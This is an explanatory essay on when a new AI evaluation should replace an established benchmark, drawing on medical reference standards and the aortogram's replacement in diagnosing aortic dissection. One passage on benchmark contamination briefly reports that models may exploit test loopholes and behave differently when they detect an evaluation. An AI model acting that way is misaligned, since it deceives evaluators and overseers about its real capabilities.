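# When a new AI evaluation should replace an established benchmark, and how long the old one should keep its status

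## Background: what a reference standard is and what AI benchmarks are used for

A reference standard is the test that people in a field treat as the best available way to answer some question, and that they use to check other tests. Medicine has used reference standards for decades. For example, a company with a quick new blood test for an infection compares its results with those of a slower method that doctors already trust. People who build and use artificial intelligence similarly compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a few benchmarks become reference standards.

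Researchers in both fields keep developing better tests. The incumbent is the test that serves as the reference standard at a given time, and the successor is a new test proposed to replace it. The aortogram, an X-ray of the body's main artery after an injection of dye, was the incumbent for diagnosing a tear in that artery's wall until newer scans replaced it.

### Reference standards in medicine

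The usual definition of a reference standard comes from STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the target condition, meaning the disease or state that the test should detect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, accepts a combination of methods as a reference standard, including later follow-up of the patient, as long as the rule for combining them is part of the standard (*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, 2007).

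Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the condition, so it describes the patients, not the test. The table uses a worked example from Habibzadeh (2022), *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, scaled down to 100 patients.

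| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Test negative | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity here is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Specificity is 72 out of 80, or 90%, and prevalence is 20%. Of the 25 positive results, 17 are correct, or 68%. That share depends heavily on prevalence. If only 2 patients in 100 had the disease, about 15% of the same test's positive results would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity are steadier, though Cohen and colleagues warn that they too vary with the setting and the group of patients.

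Filling in the columns of such a table requires knowing who is ill. In a real study, this information comes from the reference standard, so the table includes any mistakes the standard makes. If doctors used the test in the table as their reference, they would count 25 patients in 100 as ill when the true number is 20, and they would count 3 of those 20 as healthy. A reference standard can be the best available and still make many errors. The FDA acknowledges that a reference standard may be wrong for a non-negligible percentage of patients, and that some conditions have no agreed reference.

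Reference-standard status still matters because it changes what a researcher may claim. When a study compares a new test with something short of a reference standard, the FDA advises against using the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" and asks the researcher to report only how often the two tests agree. Even if the counts are identical, a mismatch counts as an error by the new test only when the comparator is a reference standard.

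Doctors often call a reference standard a gold standard. The phrase comes from the monetary system in which a country defined the value of its currency as a fixed amount of gold. In *Neville Goodman's Metaphor Watch*, Goodman (2016) traced the phrase's first appearance in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, to 1979, eight years after the United States had left gold. He counted over 36,000 papers that had used it by 2016. Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020) point out in *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle* that the 1979 source, an editorial by Rudd, was about the lack of a gold standard for measuring whether patients follow their treatment.

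Usage has since split. Cohen and colleagues keep "gold standard" for a reference that makes no errors. The HTA Glossary, a dictionary for people who assess health technology, lists the term as a synonym in its entry for *reference standard*. In *The gold standard* (2005), Claassen suspected that the Olympic Games had muddled the meaning, since a gold medal goes to the best athlete. The looser sense fits practice better, because hardly any test is free of error and doctors still call fallible ones gold standards.

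### What a benchmark score is

An AI benchmark uses a task and a scoring rule to represent some ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, takes GSM8K as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule gives credit when the model's answer exactly matches the right one.

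To produce a score, an evaluator gives the model each item in a set wording, usually more than once because a model's answers vary between attempts, then grades the answers and combines the grades into one figure. Each step involves choices. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that how attempts are combined affects what the score measures. If a model solves a problem on one of five attempts, averaging gives it 20% of the credit, a rule requiring only one success gives it full credit, and a majority rule gives it none.

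A benchmark's items are also only a sample of the tasks it could have included. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independently drawn items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Many published rankings depend on smaller gaps, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

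Whether a score deserves trust depends on its construct validity and reliability. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that people say it measures. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman describe a common gap in which a benchmark measures accuracy at answering mathematics problems but people use the score to make claims about mathematical reasoning. Reliability is how consistent the score is when someone repeats the measurement with a second run, fresh tasks of the same kind or a different grader. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity and agreement between graders as separate requirements.

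Reliability is the easier of the two to check. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a reliability check for a benchmark that measures how well AI agents work with others. Only 80% of individual test results were the same in all three runs, but the models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 or higher between runs because most of the noise averaged out. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on tasks held back from the public set.

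None of this would reveal a benchmark that consistently measures the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a likely case in BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. When a developer reports a good BBQ score, it may therefore be evidence of good reasoning rather than low bias. Correlations alone cannot prove this, since the other bias benchmarks might be the faulty ones.

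### Yardstick and judge

A reference in AI does two different jobs, and arguments about replacing one often run them together.

As a yardstick, a benchmark lets people compare models and track progress over the years. Keller and colleagues note that researchers rely heavily on standardised benchmarks for this. The tasks and scoring must stay the same, and there must be room for scores to rise. A benchmark becomes saturated when the leading models all score so near the ceiling that their results no longer tell them apart. Bean and colleagues observe that benchmarks also help determine which improvements developers regard as useful.

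An established benchmark can serve as a reference for deciding whether a newer evaluation is any good. A reference standard does the same job in a diagnostic study, and the FDA even calls the comparator in such a study a "benchmark". Social scientists test for convergent validity, which means that scores from a new instrument should correlate strongly with scores from an already validated instrument for the same concept. Desai and colleagues argue that this test is hard to apply to AI because few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so the older benchmark may itself be invalid. To avoid relying on a single bad benchmark, they compared each one with the whole group said to measure the same concept. They found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, and that capability benchmarks often agreed as well across concepts as within them.

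Human ratings are the most familiar reference standard in AI. When answers are too open-ended for exact matching, evaluators often have a language model grade them, and the International Network advises checking those grades against human judgements on a representative sample. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise calls human preference an important reference for validating automated graders. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) based its threshold on how well human annotators agreed with each other. Three annotators rated each of 1,994 items, and their average agreement was 0.801 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.5 reached 0.806 and so counted as human-like.

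People do not always agree that well. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement of only 66% and 63% in two well-known sets of human preferences. They propose a successor, SAGE, that needs no human ratings. It tests whether a grader changes its verdict when two answers swap places and whether its preferences form a consistent ranking. Human raters given the same test on complex tasks gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of the pairs.

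Yet to show that SAGE works, Feng and colleagues reported that it correlates at about 0.8 with LLMBar, a benchmark built on human annotation. They therefore relied partly on human judgement to validate a benchmark designed around its failings. Their choice is easier to defend because, in the portion of LLMBar they used, one answer is correct and the other merely looks appealing, so the human labels should be more reliable than labels that record a preference. It still shows how hard it is to stop relying on an established standard, even for people who have written at length about its faults.

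A benchmark can stop serving one of these purposes and still serve the other. Once frontier models, the most capable of their time, all score near its ceiling, it measures them poorly, but its results on weaker models may still be good evidence for checking a successor benchmark.

### Where the medical comparison is loose

Sensitivity and specificity describe diagnostic tests, which classify one patient at a time, so they carry over most directly to graders, which pass or fail one answer at a time. A benchmark gives each model a score, so evaluators have to compare scores or rankings, and they have few models to compare. A diagnostic study can enrol hundreds of unrelated patients, while Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families and had to allow for similarities within families when they calculated their margins of error.

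AI benchmarks also measure something less definite than medical tests do. For some diseases, an autopsy eventually settles the diagnosis. No equivalent examination establishes whether a model "reasons", and people disagree about what the word should mean. Among the benchmark papers that defined what they measured, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested.

The largest difference from medicine is that AI models change in response to the test. Developers work to raise their scores on the benchmarks that buyers and rivals watch. Benchmark questions and answers also end up in training data, which evaluators call contamination. The International Network notes that a model trained on a test's contents may score higher than it would on unseen material, that models sometimes exploit loopholes in the test, and that their behaviour may shift when the input contains signs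 of an evaluation. Contamination was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An established medical test usually loses its status because a better one has appeared, but an AI benchmark can get worse even if its tasks stay the same and no replacement is available.

### The customary rule

In medicine, the old test customarily remains the reference standard until a new one is widely accepted. Similarly, the FDA says that what counts as the best available method, and so as the reference standard, "is established by opinion and practice" in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community. Claassen advises researchers to compare a new test with a "time honoured alternative".

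The World Health Organization's guidelines on testing for hepatitis B and C illustrate this rule. *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* reports that the reviewers mostly compared newer tests with the standard test and often found the newer ones less accurate, though the evidence was generally of low quality. They often had no clear reference for the accuracy of the standard test itself, which served as the "de facto" gold standard. The guideline group still considered strong recommendations for the standard test acceptable. That was reasonable, given the weak evidence for the newer tests and the value of a stable comparator, but the standard test did not have to meet the same requirement to demonstrate its accuracy.

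The rule accurately describes what doctors do, but it gives no guidance to someone deciding whether to accept a new test, because acceptance is what they are trying to decide. It can also become circular. The established test is the standard because people accept it, and a new test that gives different results then looks wrong. Goodman remarks that a better test becomes the gold standard, "except that not everyone will necessarily agree".

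Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) point out in *Comparative accuracy* that a new test may be better than an existing one because it is more accurate, safer, quicker or easier to interpret. Magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography, an older X-ray examination of the spine, in most centres for detecting spinal cord injuries, partly because it was simpler and involved no radiation. Doctors use some new tests alongside the existing one instead of replacing it, either beforehand, to decide who needs the existing test, or afterwards, to catch its mistakes.

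For AI benchmarks, waiting for general agreement carries an added risk, because the established benchmark may be losing validity in the meantime. But replacing it early makes past and present models hard to compare. What evidence should be required before a new evaluation replaces an established benchmark? Once that evidence exists, how long should the old benchmark keep its status, and for which purposes?

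## How newer imaging replaced the aortogram in diagnosing aortic dissection

Newer scans found tears that aortograms missed, and they replaced the aortogram in the late twentieth century. Emergency doctors mostly turned to computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, because it was quick and widely available. Magnetic resonance angiography (MRA), which pictures blood vessels with a strong magnet and radio waves, was also more accurate than the aortogram, but it never became the usual first test.

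### What an aortogram shows and what it misses

The aorta's wall has three layers. In an aortic dissection, the innermost layer tears and blood pushes into the middle layer, splitting the wall along its length. Blood then runs through two channels, the original one (the true lumen) and a new one inside the wall (the false lumen), with a thin flap of tissue between them. The aorta can burst, or the dissection can block the arteries that supply the heart, brain and gut.

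Treatment depends on where the split is. If it involves the ascending aorta, the stretch nearest the heart, doctors call it type A and usually operate. They usually treat type B, which lies further along, with drugs that lower blood pressure. Hagan, Nienaber and colleagues (2000), in *The International Registry of Acute Aortic Dissection (IRAD)*, reported that 27.4% of 464 patients at 12 large referral hospitals between 1996 and 1998 died in hospital. Cigarroa, Isselbacher and colleagues (1993), in *Diagnostic Imaging in the Evaluation of Suspected Aortic Dissection*, put early mortality without treatment at up to 1% per hour. The symptoms can also resemble those of a heart attack, and the clot-dissolving drugs that doctors give for some heart attacks can cause fatal bleeding in a patient with a dissection.

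To make an aortogram, a doctor threads a thin tube called a catheter through an artery in the groin and up into the aorta, injects an iodine-based dye and takes X-rays as the dye flows. The X-rays show the outline of the blood-filled space. A dissection typically appears as two columns of dye with a thin line between them, or as a narrowing of the true lumen, the aorta's original channel. The X-rays also show which of the aorta's branches the dissection has reached and whether the valve at the base of the aorta leaks.

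An aortogram shows flowing blood but not the aortic wall. If the blood in the false lumen has clotted, or if the wall has bled internally without a tear (an intramural haematoma), the dye can't enter and the aorta may look normal. *Pitfalls in diagnosis of aortic dissection by angiography* (1991) describes how an aortogram can also miss a dissection when the two channels overlap in the image, or when the X-ray catches a very thin flap face-on instead of edge-on.

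In a comparison of 65 patients whose dissections had been confirmed by surgery or CT, aortograms missed 15. A clotted false lumen or a haematoma probably explained 13 of those misses. Ultrasound from inside the oesophagus found all 15 but missed two others that showed clearly on the aortogram.

The aortogram is also risky and slow. The doctor has to work inside a damaged artery, and the dye can harm the kidneys or set off an allergic reaction. In *The diagnosis of thoracic aortic dissection by noninvasive imaging procedures*, a study of 110 patients with suspected dissection, Nienaber, von Kodolitsch and colleagues (1993) recorded three deaths between the aortogram and surgery. Two other patients died during or soon after CT and ultrasound. Patients this ill can die during any delay, so these deaths don't prove that the aortogram killed anyone, but they do show how little time there was for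 a slow test.

### How the newer scans see the same tear

In CT, an X-ray source circles the patient and a computer turns the readings into slices. Staff inject the dye into a vein instead of through a catheter in the aorta. In a slice across the aorta, the flap appears as a line dividing a circle, with the two channels side by side so that neither hides the other. CT also shows the aortic wall. *Aorta unveiled*, a 2025 review, recommends an extra scan without dye to pick up haematomas, and timing the images to the heartbeat when scanning the part of the aorta nearest the heart.

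Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces slices and shows the aortic wall, without X-rays or iodine dye. Magnetic resonance angiography (MRA) is a form of MRI set up to show the vessels, often with its own injected contrast agent. Early studies of dissection generally reported on MRI, so the accuracy people now quote for MRA comes partly from studies of a related but different scan.

Transoesophageal ultrasound views the aorta from the oesophagus, or gullet, which runs close to it. The patient swallows a probe, usually under sedation, and the doctor watches the flap and the flow of blood live at the bedside. Air in the windpipe blocks the view of a short stretch near the top of the aorta, and sound echoing between surfaces can create the image of a flap that is not there. Ordinary ultrasound through the chest wall detects far fewer dissections, only 59.3% in the study by Nienaber and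 colleagues.

### Checking the usual figures

MRA is more sensitive and specific than the aortogram, as popular accounts say, but their figures don't match the main studies for either test. They give the aortogram a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 87%, and MRA a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92%.

Erbel, Engberding and colleagues studied 164 consecutive patients with suspected dissection at several European hospitals (*Echocardiography in diagnosis of aortic dissection*, 1989). Half of them, 82, had one. The study compared ultrasound (through the chest wall and the oesophagus together) with CT and aortography, but not with MRI, which hospitals could not yet offer in emergencies. Nienaber and colleagues examined their 110 patients with ultrasound, CT and MRI, and compared the results blind.

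| Sensitivity / specificity, % | Popular figures | Erbel and colleagues | Nienaber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortogram | 83 / 87 | 88 / 94 | no figure; served as part of the truth |
| CT | – | 83 / 100 | 98.3 (probably 93.8) / 87.1 |
| Transoesophageal ultrasound | – | 99 / 98 (with chest-wall ultrasound) | 97.7 / 76.9 |
| MRI or MRA | 95 / 92 | not tested | 98.3 / 97.8 |

The popular figures for the aortogram are therefore lower than the 1989 results. Perhaps by coincidence, 83% and 87% both appear in these studies as figures for CT, 83% as its sensitivity in 1989 and 87% as its specificity in 1993. The popular figures for MRA are lower than the 1993 results for MRI.

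The CT sensitivity of 98.3%, from the abstract of the 1993 paper, is almost certainly a mistake. Razavi's 1995 review in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* reprinted the same study's results for four groups of dissections. CT's sensitivity was below 100% in three of them (94.1%, 80.0% and 93.3%), so it must have missed at least three dissections. Even if all 110 patients had had a dissection, three misses would limit the sensitivity to 97.3%. Swapping the 8 and the 3 gives 93.8%, which would fit these results.

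Small samples explain some of the wide variation in results for the same test. In the 65-patient comparison, the aortogram had a sensitivity of 77%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a true value of 83% would be consistent with those data. The mix of cases also matters, because the aortogram will look worse in a study with many clotted or haematoma-type dissections than in one with few.

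Doctors also chose which patients had which test. Erbel and colleagues reported that 96% of positive aortograms and 84% of negative ones were correct. Those figures fit a group in which about 60% of patients had a dissection, compared with 50% in the whole study. The aortogram results must therefore come from a selected group of patients, which makes the comparison with ultrasound less even than the percentages suggest.

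The machines were changing as well. The 1989 study used early CT scanners with a single row of detectors. In a letter replying to the 1993 papers, Hartnell, Costello and colleagues (1993) complained that CT and MRI were improving so fast that results gathered over five years no longer reflected the best current practice. A comparison of 49 patients with suspected dissection, published in 1996, supported their complaint. Spiral CT, which scans continuously as the patient moves through the machine, detected every dissection and raised no false alarms. MRI and transoesophageal ultrasound also detected every dissection, each with a specificity of 94%.

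In a 2006 meta-analysis of 16 studies with 1,139 patients, Shiga and colleagues found that the newer scans, transoesophageal ultrasound, spiral CT and MRI, were similarly accurate. Pooled sensitivity was 98–100% and pooled specificity was 95–98%.

### What the studies used as the truth

If researchers had scored every new scan against the aortogram, each tear that only the new scan found would have counted as a false alarm. They could show that the newer scans were more accurate because surgeons and pathologists looked at some of the aortas directly, during surgery or at autopsy, and could see whether the wall had split regardless of what the earlier images showed.

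Direct inspection covered only some of the patients, though. Nienaber and colleagues had surgical findings for 62 of their 110 patients, autopsy findings for 7 and aortograms for 64, with some patients having more than one. At least 41 had neither surgery nor an autopsy, so their MRI results were checked against the aortogram. Any dissection that MRI found and the aortogram missed would have counted as a false positive for MRI, so MRI's true specificity may have been higher than the measured 97.8%.

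The 1989 study had the opposite bias. Erbel and colleagues used ultrasound, along with CT, aortography, surgery and autopsy, to settle the final diagnosis. A test that helps determine the diagnosis will tend to agree with it, a problem called incorporation bias. Ultrasound's figures of 99% and 98% are probably too high for that reason. Its specificity of only 76.9% in the 1993 study, which didn't use ultrasound to settle the diagnosis, supports that suspicion. Even so, the 65-patient comparison also found transoesophageal ultrasound far more sensitive than the aortogram.

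Surgery is also an imperfect way to check a scan's accuracy. Surgeons mostly operate on people whose scans look positive, so their findings reveal false alarms well but are much less likely to reveal dissections that every scan missed. Some later studies also followed patients with negative scans, since a dissection becomes unlikely if the patient stays well for long enough. The 1996 comparison relied on follow-up for 12 of its 49 patients, surgery for 23, angiography for 9 and autopsy for 5.

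So no single study of the aortogram was conclusive. The case against it was convincing because it rested on several kinds of evidence with different faults, and because there was a clear physical reason that the aortogram missed some dissections, since an X-ray of dye cannot show a channel that the dye never enters.

### From first evidence to disuse

*Initiating a New Era of Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Therapy*, a 2021 retrospective on work in Mainz and Essen, Germany, dates the first description of a dissection by transoesophageal ultrasound to 1984. In 1987 the Mainz group reported that the method had correctly identified all 21 patients with dissections. Multicentre results followed in 1989. The method's supporters still needed "many years" to persuade colleagues that it was the method of choice in an emergency.

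By January 1993, Nienaber and colleagues were recommending that doctors stop relying on the aortogram. They advised MRI for all stable patients and transoesophageal ultrasound for those too unstable to move, and argued that one noninvasive test could be enough. Nearly three years later, Razavi still described the aortogram as the gold standard.

By then, or very soon afterwards, doctors had largely stopped using the aortogram as the first test. Hagan and colleagues recorded the first imaging test for 453 of the patients in their registry, which began enrolment in January 1996. CT came first for 61.1%, ultrasound for 32.7%, the aortogram for 4.4% and MRI for 1.8%. Figures from the registry in 2002 were almost the same, with 4% for angiography and 1% for MRI. Hagan and colleagues called the aortogram "previously the criterion standard", another term for a reference standard. The registry began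 too late to show when the decline started, and its large referral hospitals may have changed faster than smaller ones.

That means the aortogram fell out of use within about nine years of the 1989 study, possibly much sooner. Official advice has been slower to rule it out. The American Heart Association's 2022 guideline does not recommend it as a first test, because it is invasive and has limited sensitivity. But the American College of Radiology, in *Suspected Acute Aortic Syndrome*, still rates it "may be appropriate", one step below CT and MRA.

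Aortography was still being called the benchmark in 2023, decades after most doctors had stopped using it for diagnosis. *The Role of Multimodality Imaging Approach in Acute Aortic Syndromes*, a review published that year, states that other techniques have almost completely replaced aortography, but also that it "remains the benchmark against which all other imaging modalities should be measured". The second claim is hard to defend, because the same review calls the newer techniques equally accurate, and the direct comparisons suggest that at least some of them are better.

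In 1989 Erbel and colleagues considered the aortogram necessary for working out which branches of the aorta a dissection had reached. CT now shows those branches well, but doctors still use aortography to guide repairs from inside the vessel, such as placing a stent. They may also use it when a patient already needs an X-ray of the heart's own arteries.

### Why CT came first

Judging by the 1993 accuracy figures, MRI should have replaced the aortogram. It matched or beat the other scans on sensitivity, and its specificity was clearly the highest. Yet only 8 of the 453 registry patients had MRI first, even though Nienaber, who had recommended it, was one of the registry's leading authors.

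Hagan and colleagues suggested that the choice of first scan might reflect availability more than preference. They listed the likely obstacles to MRI as limited access, delay, difficulty monitoring a patient inside the machine, and metal implants that are unsafe near the magnet. An MRI scan can take 20 to 30 minutes, which is a long time for a patient with aortic dissection to be out of easy reach.

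A rough calculation shows how speed can outweigh accuracy. If MRI were one percentage point more sensitive than CT, it would catch one more dissection in every 100. Missing that dissection on CT would not always be fatal, because doctors often order another scan; registry patients had an average of 1.83 imaging studies each. Untreated dissection kills up to 1% of patients per hour, so delaying diagnosis by an hour to use MRI could lead to as many as one death per 100 patients with dissections. Once the gap in sensitivity had shrunk to about one point, an hour's delay was enough to cancel MRI's advantage.

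Ultrasound had the advantage in speed. Erbel and colleagues reported that it could give a diagnosis within 15 minutes, and it can be done at the bedside. But it needs a skilled operator, has a blind spot and cannot follow the aorta well into the abdomen. CT covers the whole aorta and its branches in one quick scan. Doctors in the registry weighed these strengths by type of dissection. They used ultrasound first in 42.2% of type A cases, which lie near the heart, where ultrasound gives a fairly good view. In type B cases, they used it first in only 14.9% and CT first in 75.4%.

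CT is still the usual first test. *Initiating a New Era of Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Therapy* reports that about two-thirds of emergency patients have it first, and some population-based studies put the figure at around three-quarters. *Aorta unveiled* says that CT angiography, a CT scan with dye timed to fill the arteries, is preferred because it is fast, widely available and highly accurate.

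Garg, Grist and Nagpal, in *MR Angiography for Aortic Diseases*, describe MRA as mainly a test for non-emergency disease and repeated follow-up, where avoiding radiation matters more, and as a good alternative for patients who cannot have CT. Emergency doctors rarely need that alternative. *MR angiography can guide ED management of suspected acute aortic dissection* reports that a search of emergency department records from January 2010 to June 2016 found only 50 orders for MRA to check for a dissection, 42 of them because the patient had an allergy to CT dye or poor kidney function.

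Several types of scan therefore replaced the aortogram, each with its own use. Accuracy studies showed that doctors could safely give it up, but when scans were similarly accurate, doctors chose which to use first on practical grounds.

### What made the transition tractable

Aortic dissection stayed the same between 1989 and 1998 while the tests for it changed, so researchers could combine evidence from different years. The boundaries of the diagnosis did shift somewhat. Hagan and colleagues' registry included 46 patients with intramural haematomas, a condition that doctors were recognising more often and that aortograms tend to miss. Counting these cases made the aortogram look worse than it had under a narrower definition. But there was a good medical reason to count them, because the haematomas were real and patients with them died about as often as patients with classic tears.

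Researchers could also check the imaging results against what a surgeon or pathologist saw in the aorta, though only for some patients. In the registry, 159 of the 464 patients survived on drug treatment alone, so no one confirmed their diagnosis this way. The patients whose aortas were inspected were still enough to show that the dissections the aortogram missed were real and not false alarms from the newer scans.

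Finally, an AI model can learn to pass a test, and its developers may try to make it pass. Neither problem arose with aortic dissection, which can spread between scans but does not come to look normal on an aortogram because it has been tested. A test's accuracy could change because the scanner improved or the mix of patients shifted, and researchers could check for both.

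## Why a better test can look worse when the old test is the judge

Without the findings from surgery and autopsy, researchers would have had to judge MRA against the aortogram. MRA would then have looked less specific than the aortogram and no more sensitive.

### A thousand patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a suspected aortic dissection and 500 of them really have one. Suppose too that the aortogram has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 87%, and that MRA has 95% and 92%. These are the popular figures, although they don't match the main studies. Finally, assume that the tests err independently, so MRA is just as likely to miss a dissection whether or not the aortogram missed it, and just as likely to give a false alarm whether or not the aortogram gave one.

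The aortogram detects 415 of the 500 dissections and gives 65 false positives, so 480 patients have a positive aortogram. MRA detects 95% of the 415, or about 394, and wrongly flags 8% of the 65, or about 5, so both tests are positive for 399 patients. The same steps give the values in the other cells.

| | Aortogram positive | Aortogram negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRA positive | 399 (394 with a dissection, 5 without) | 116 (81 with, 35 without) | 515 |
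| MRA negative | 81 (21 with, 60 without) | 404 (4 with, 400 without) | 485 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

A researcher who has only the two scans can't see the numbers in brackets. If she treats the aortogram as the truth, she will report a sensitivity for MRA of 399 out of 480, or 83%, and a specificity of 404 out of 520, or 78%.

Most of the errors she counts are cases that MRA got right. Of its 116 apparent false alarms, 81 are dissections that the aortogram missed, and of its 81 apparent misses, 60 are patients without a dissection. MRA actually makes 65 errors and the aortogram 150, but she counts 197 for MRA. Laboratories face the same problem when they compare a genetic test for an infection with culture, the older method of growing the microbe in a dish. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* points out that a "false positive" may be a real infection that the culture missed.

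### The general formula

Let *p* be the share of patients who have the condition, Sn and Sp the new test's true sensitivity and specificity, and Sn₀ and Sp₀ those of the old test. If the errors are independent, then:

Apparent sensitivity = [*p* Sn₀ Sn + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp₀)(1 − Sp)] / [*p* Sn₀ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp₀)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*) Sp₀ Sp + *p*(1 − Sn₀)(1 − Sn)] / [(1 − *p*) Sp₀ + *p*(1 − Sn₀)]

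The top of each fraction is the share of patients for whom the two tests agree on that result, rightly or wrongly. The bottom is the share with that result on the old test. If the old test is perfect, the formulas give the new test's true figures.

Both formulas include *p*, so the apparent figures change with prevalence even when neither test changes. The table gives these figures for MRA and for an imaginary perfect test, both scored against the aortogram.

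| Patients with a dissection | MRA: apparent sensitivity / specificity, % | Perfect test: apparent sensitivity / specificity, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 / 90 | 42 / 98 |
| 30% | 72 / 85 | 73 / 92 |
| 50% | 83 / 78 | 86 / 84 |
| 70% | 90 / 65 | 94 / 69 |
| 90% | 94 / 37 | 98 / 36 |

When dissections are rare, most positive aortograms are false alarms, so a good test appears less sensitive because it correctly clears those patients. When dissections are common, most negative aortograms are missed cases, so a good test's apparent specificity falls sharply because it detects them. At 10% prevalence, MRA looks slightly more sensitive than a perfect test because a few of its false alarms happen to coincide with the aortogram's.

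Sensitivity and specificity are supposed to stay fairly steady when prevalence changes, but only if the reference is accurate. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% and scored it against references of varying quality. Even a reference that was right 90% of the time, and so more accurate than the classifier, distorted the results. At a prevalence of 10%, the classifier's apparent sensitivity against that reference works out to only 50%.

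If researchers know how often the old test errs, they can work back from the observed results to the new test's true accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tests one such correction, by Staquet and colleagues. For the thousand patients above, the correction gives MRA a sensitivity of (515 × 0.87 − 116) / (480 − 130), or 95%, which is the true value. In one clinical dataset, a cell test for precancerous changes had a sensitivity of 65% when scored against biopsy, and 89% after correction for biopsy's errors.

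But the correction requires the old test's error rates, which usually come from an earlier comparison with something better. The simulations also showed that the correction can produce impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. It also failed when the tests' errors were clearly related.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

Two tests often make related errors. Foody notes that it is hard to assume their errors are independent when both rely on the same phenomenon. For example, any other test that shows only flowing dye would tend to miss the same clotted channels as the aortogram.

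Suppose such a test misses all 85 dissections that the aortogram misses and 15 more, and gives the same 65 false alarms plus another 10. Its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity 85%, both worse than the aortogram's. Yet it is positive for 465 of the 480 patients with a positive aortogram and negative for 510 of the other 520. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 97% and its apparent specificity 98%, so it looks much better than MRA.

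Weaker links between errors can also mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a reference test that detects half of all cases and gives no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease.

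Foody's most extreme simulation used a classifier no better than a coin toss. The reference was wrong 30% of the time, and the classifier repeated all of the reference's errors. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

When two new tests are judged against a flawed reference, the bias in the difference between them can be fairly small, according to simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. But the bias became strong when only one of the tests shared the reference's errors. If the reference is an established benchmark, a new evaluation that works differently is therefore at a particular disadvantage against one that closely copies the benchmark.

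### Why agreement cannot show which test is better

The table of 1,000 patients also fits a different set of facts. Suppose the aortogram's true sensitivity and specificity were 91.5% and 95.5%, and MRA's were 86.5% and 83.5%. With half the patients ill and independent errors as before, the four cells would still be 399, 116, 81 and 404. Doctors would be right to prefer MRA only in the first case, but they cannot work out from those four numbers which case they are in.

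The FDA reaches the same conclusion. When a new test agrees poorly with a comparator that is not a reference standard, the new test may be better or inaccurate, and the agency says there is "no statistical solution" to finding out which. Researchers then report positive and negative agreement rates, and they must state the direction of the comparison because the rates depend on it. For example, MRA's agreement with the aortogram is 83% and 78%, while the aortogram's agreement with MRA is 78% and 83%.

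A single figure for overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement about positive results. At 10% prevalence, MRA and the aortogram agree on 81% of patients, mostly because both are negative for most people, but MRA is positive for only 44% of those with a positive aortogram.

High agreement with the old test may be enough to show that a cheaper or safer test can substitute for it, but not that the new test is better. Showing that takes evidence from outside the two tests, such as the "fair umpire" that Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks propose in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* The umpire is a third test that may be imperfect but favours neither of the other two.

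### Correcting an automated grader

The same algebra applies when a language model grades the answers of other models. The share of answers that are truly correct takes the place of prevalence. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The observed pass rate is then:

Observed pass rate = *p* Sn + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

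Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The grader passes 540 of the correct answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so the model scores 62%. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula that reverses this step, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test:

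*p* = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Sn + Sp − 1)

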